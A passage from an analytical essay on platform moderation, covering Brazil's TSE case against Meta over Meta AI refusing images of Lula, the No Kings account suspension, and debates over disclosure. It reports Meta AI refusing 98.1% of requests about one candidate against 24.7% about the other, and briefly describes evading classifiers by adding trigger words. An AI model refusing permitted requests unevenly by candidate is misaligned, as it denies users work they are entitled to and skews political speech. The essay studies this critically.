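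One complaint was about Meta AI, the company's chatbot and image generator, which refused to make montages of Lula, according to *TSE ordena que Meta trate de forma igual campanhas* (Panho, 2026). Another was about automatic translation, which had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about Bolsonaro. The Portuguese words, *presidiário* and *presidente*, look alike, so this may well have been an ordinary translation error. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo also reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

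#### The court's orders and Meta's answer

On 15 October, the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally. Correio do Povo's *TSE determina isonomia após IA da Meta barrar imagens de Lula* gives the penalty for disobeying as 500,000 reais a day, or about $90,000. The court's own summary of the case, the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, lists seventeen separate orders. Among other things, Meta had to:

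- stop reducing the reach of political posts about either candidate, except where electoral law allowed it
- have people review automated restrictions on the campaigns' advertising accounts
- finish investigating 255 profiles that the coalition considered fake
- apply the same criterion to both candidates in Meta AI
- supply technical information about the reach of posts and the AI tool's filters

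The court found Meta's first response insufficient and on 19 October gave it 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Meta replied the next day. According to *Meta presta informações ao TSE e nega descumprimento de decisão* (Macia, 2026), it denied disobeying the court and said it treated the two candidates equally. It listed seventeen measures of its own, such as a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on a campaign's advertising account within two hours. It attributed the problems to unrelated technical faults, anti-fraud measures and compliance with regulations.

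Electoral prosecutors asked for a fine of up to a million reais a day, citing problems with both the distribution of political posts and the AI tool, according to *MPE pede multa à Meta por descumprir ordem do TSE* (Fontes, 2026). They told the court that Meta had not explained how the tool treated content about each candidate. They also argued that the errors varied by candidate, and that this undermined the claim that they were technical faults.

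That argument goes too far, because technical faults can easily affect one side more than the other. Perspective, for example, learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity without anyone intending it. But uneven errors count against Meta's other defence, that it applied "the same rules to every candidate, every party, and every political viewpoint". Facebook's race-blind hate speech policy also set the same rules for everyone, but the company's software enforced them unequally.

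#### Two refusal rates

Meta eventually told the court that, before it corrected the tool, Meta AI had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other. The court's summary doesn't name the candidates, but the complaint was about pictures of Lula, so the higher figure is presumably for him.

People may have asked for different things. If more of the requests about Lula were for deceptive pictures, a tool that applied the same standard to everyone would refuse more of them. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since nearly every request about Lula would have had to break the rules. The best test would be to send the tool the same requests with only the names swapped, as Jigsaw's researchers did with identity terms. This type of case follows a fast procedure that excludes expert investigation, so the court could not order this test and had to rely on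 the documents in front of it.

The figures don't show whom the difference helped, either. A tool that blocks images of Lula stops his supporters from making campaign images and his opponents from making mocking ones. Its designers might have added the block to protect a sitting president from fake pictures. Without the filter's rules or training examples, an outsider can't tell whether the block is a deliberate safeguard or a fault. The distinction affects the remedy, because a safeguard should probably be extended to both candidates, while a fault needs repair.

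#### The fine

The court ruled on 10 November, more than two weeks after Lula won with 51.8% of the vote. ABC News' *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3M for failing to comply with court orders* (2026) reports that the justices unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais (about $1.3 million). The fine was 500,000 reais a day for three days and 1 million reais a day for six.

The court fined Meta for how the company responded to the orders. It found no evidence so far that Meta had tried to influence the election. Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze, who wrote the decision, said that such a finding would need strong evidence of intent and a full trial. He also declined to find that Meta had disrespected the court, according to Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens*.

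Meta had obeyed several orders in full. For example, it had lifted the mistaken restrictions on the Lula campaign's advertising account and delivered the paid promotion that the campaign was owed. It had obeyed others late or only in part. To show that it had stopped reducing the reach of political posts, it gave only general assurances of equal treatment. About a fifth of the entries in its report on suspended advertisements were incomplete. The TSE also criticised Meta for giving information in a foreign language and as combined totals, which made it hard to check.

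Meta had 48 hours to report the steps it was taking, but the court received a full report only after the vote. Someone who wants to contest a restriction during a campaign needs the reasons in time to use them, as the Brazilian breast cancer campaigner did during Pink October. The $1.3 million fine gives Meta little incentive to be faster next time, because the company takes in that much in about three and a half minutes, based on last year's revenue of $201 billion.

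The dispute is ongoing. Bolsonaro's campaign joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too, and federal prosecutors have filed a separate civil suit over Meta's blocking of accounts.

The refusal rates are still the most informative thing anyone obtained from Meta in this dispute. A statement of reasons covers one decision and goes to one person, and nobody could have found a gap between 24.7% and 98.1% by reading such statements one at a time. But someone whose own request Meta AI had refused couldn't learn why from the two rates.

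### The No Kings suspension

Meta faced a similar accusation in the United States that month. On 17 October, the No Kings coalition held its fourth national day of protest and encouraged people to vote early. At about 1:30 p.m., at the height of the protests, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account for about 90 minutes. The account's administrators could not get back in for several hours.

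On the day itself, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, he wrote that Meta's security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's language model, "reading profiles, posts, and hashtags" in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly taken the account down.

Both explanations concern the behaviour of an account. If either is correct, no classifier judged what No Kings had written, so the suspension is not evidence of how Meta's software treats political speech. The coalition also passed on reports that posts with its hashtag seemed to be restricted. Those reports would be closer to such evidence, but Wallace gives no data to confirm them.

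The episode does show that a quick explanation can be unreliable, even from a senior executive. The first explanation may have been an honest guess, since the security system had detected a burst of activity and a protest would be an obvious cause. But acting on it would have solved the wrong problem. If the coalition had posted too much, it could have spread its posts over the day, or Meta could have allowed more activity during large events. If a tool had read too many pages, the coalition needed to disconnect it.

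It also shows that a politically neutral rule can still mainly affect people engaged in politics. For example, a limit on bursts of activity can easily restrict a campaign on its most important day, but will rarely affect someone who posts holiday photos.

### How much should a platform disclose?

In an October report cited by Wallace, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that platforms have disclosed little about how their automated systems work or are tested. York and McSherry recall that EFF called in 2020 for automated moderation to be "highly transparent". Companies have three main reasons to resist disclosure: it could help users evade moderation, reveal trade secrets and add costs.

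#### Evasion

People who know how a classifier works can word their posts to evade it. In the chess classifier, "I'm going to kill you on Saturday" scored 0.82 without the game-word feature. If the platform restored that feature and published its weight of −2.5, someone making a real threat could add the word "chess" and lower the score to 0.27. Meta has seen people mention cancer to get pornography past its nudity filter.

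Secrecy gives limited protection, however, because a determined spammer can open a hundred accounts, post a hundred versions of a message and see which survive. An ordinary user has one account and can't risk losing it by experimenting, so honest users may end up knowing less than spammers about how the classifier works.

Much of the information the chess player needs would also be of little use to someone trying to evade the classifier. Knowing that annotators ignored tone doesn't help anyone disguise a threat, because the classifier is likely to flag jokes and threats alike. Error rates for each language are slightly riskier to disclose, since they show where enforcement is weak, but people who post abuse in a poorly moderated language have probably noticed already.

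The case for secrecy is stronger for security systems like the one that suspended No Kings. If Meta published exactly how many pages a connected tool may read, data-gathering programs would stay just below that limit. Meta could still have told the coalition that a connected tool was the problem without revealing the limit.

#### Trade secrets

A trained model is expensive to build, so a company has good reason not to release it. Labelling instructions and error rates reveal much less, and OpenAI has published a fair amount of both without apparent damage to its business.

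Companies can also show confidential material to an outsider who must keep it secret. The Brazilian court considered sealed documents. The Digital Services Act lets regulators demand that very large platforms explain how their algorithms work and are tested, and it requires those platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. These arrangements can expose a bad threshold or a biased set of labels, but they don't help a user with a complaint, because the user never learns what the regulator found.

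The Act also requires very large platforms to publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation in each official EU language. These could reveal a gap like the one between English and the other languages in the invented example. But Arabic is not an official EU language, so a platform could comply without disclosing that its Arabic classifier was wrong 77% of the time.

#### Cost

Individual explanations are expensive if people write them. Suppose users make ten million complaints in three months, and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. That comes to 500,000 hours, or the work of about 1,000 full-time staff over those months. A platform the size of Facebook could afford this, but a small forum with the same rate of complaints per user might not, which is one reason for the Act's exemption.

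Language models can write explanations far more cheaply, but the stated reason may have had no part in the decision, so a person would still need to check it against the rule.

General disclosures cost much less per user. A platform has to publish its labelling instructions only once for each version, however many posts it removes. Measuring error rates costs more, because people have to judge a fresh sample in every language. Reviewers are hardest to find for the smallest languages, where the errors are also likely to be worst.

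#### The Oversight Board's inquiry

On 1 October 2026, shortly before the disputes in Brazil and the United States, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into the use of language models for moderation. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and better moderation in languages with little training data. The Board also warns of bias, invented output and trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and doubts whether such systems can be trusted in a crisis.

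It has asked the public how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when software should pass a case to a person, what users should learn about a decision, and how outsiders should test the systems. The questions about appeals and testing are relevant to Meta's 13% claim, which nobody outside the company can assess without knowing who graded the decisions and how the errors were distributed across languages.

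The Board may be able to find out, because Meta has given it early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The confidentiality avoids most objections about evasion and trade secrets. But readers of the Board's report will have to trust its judgment wherever it can't publish the evidence, and Meta pays for the Board's work. The Board has called for independent oversight and for the data needed to assess performance accurately. Its report will offer guidance to the whole industry, but no company will be obliged to follow it.
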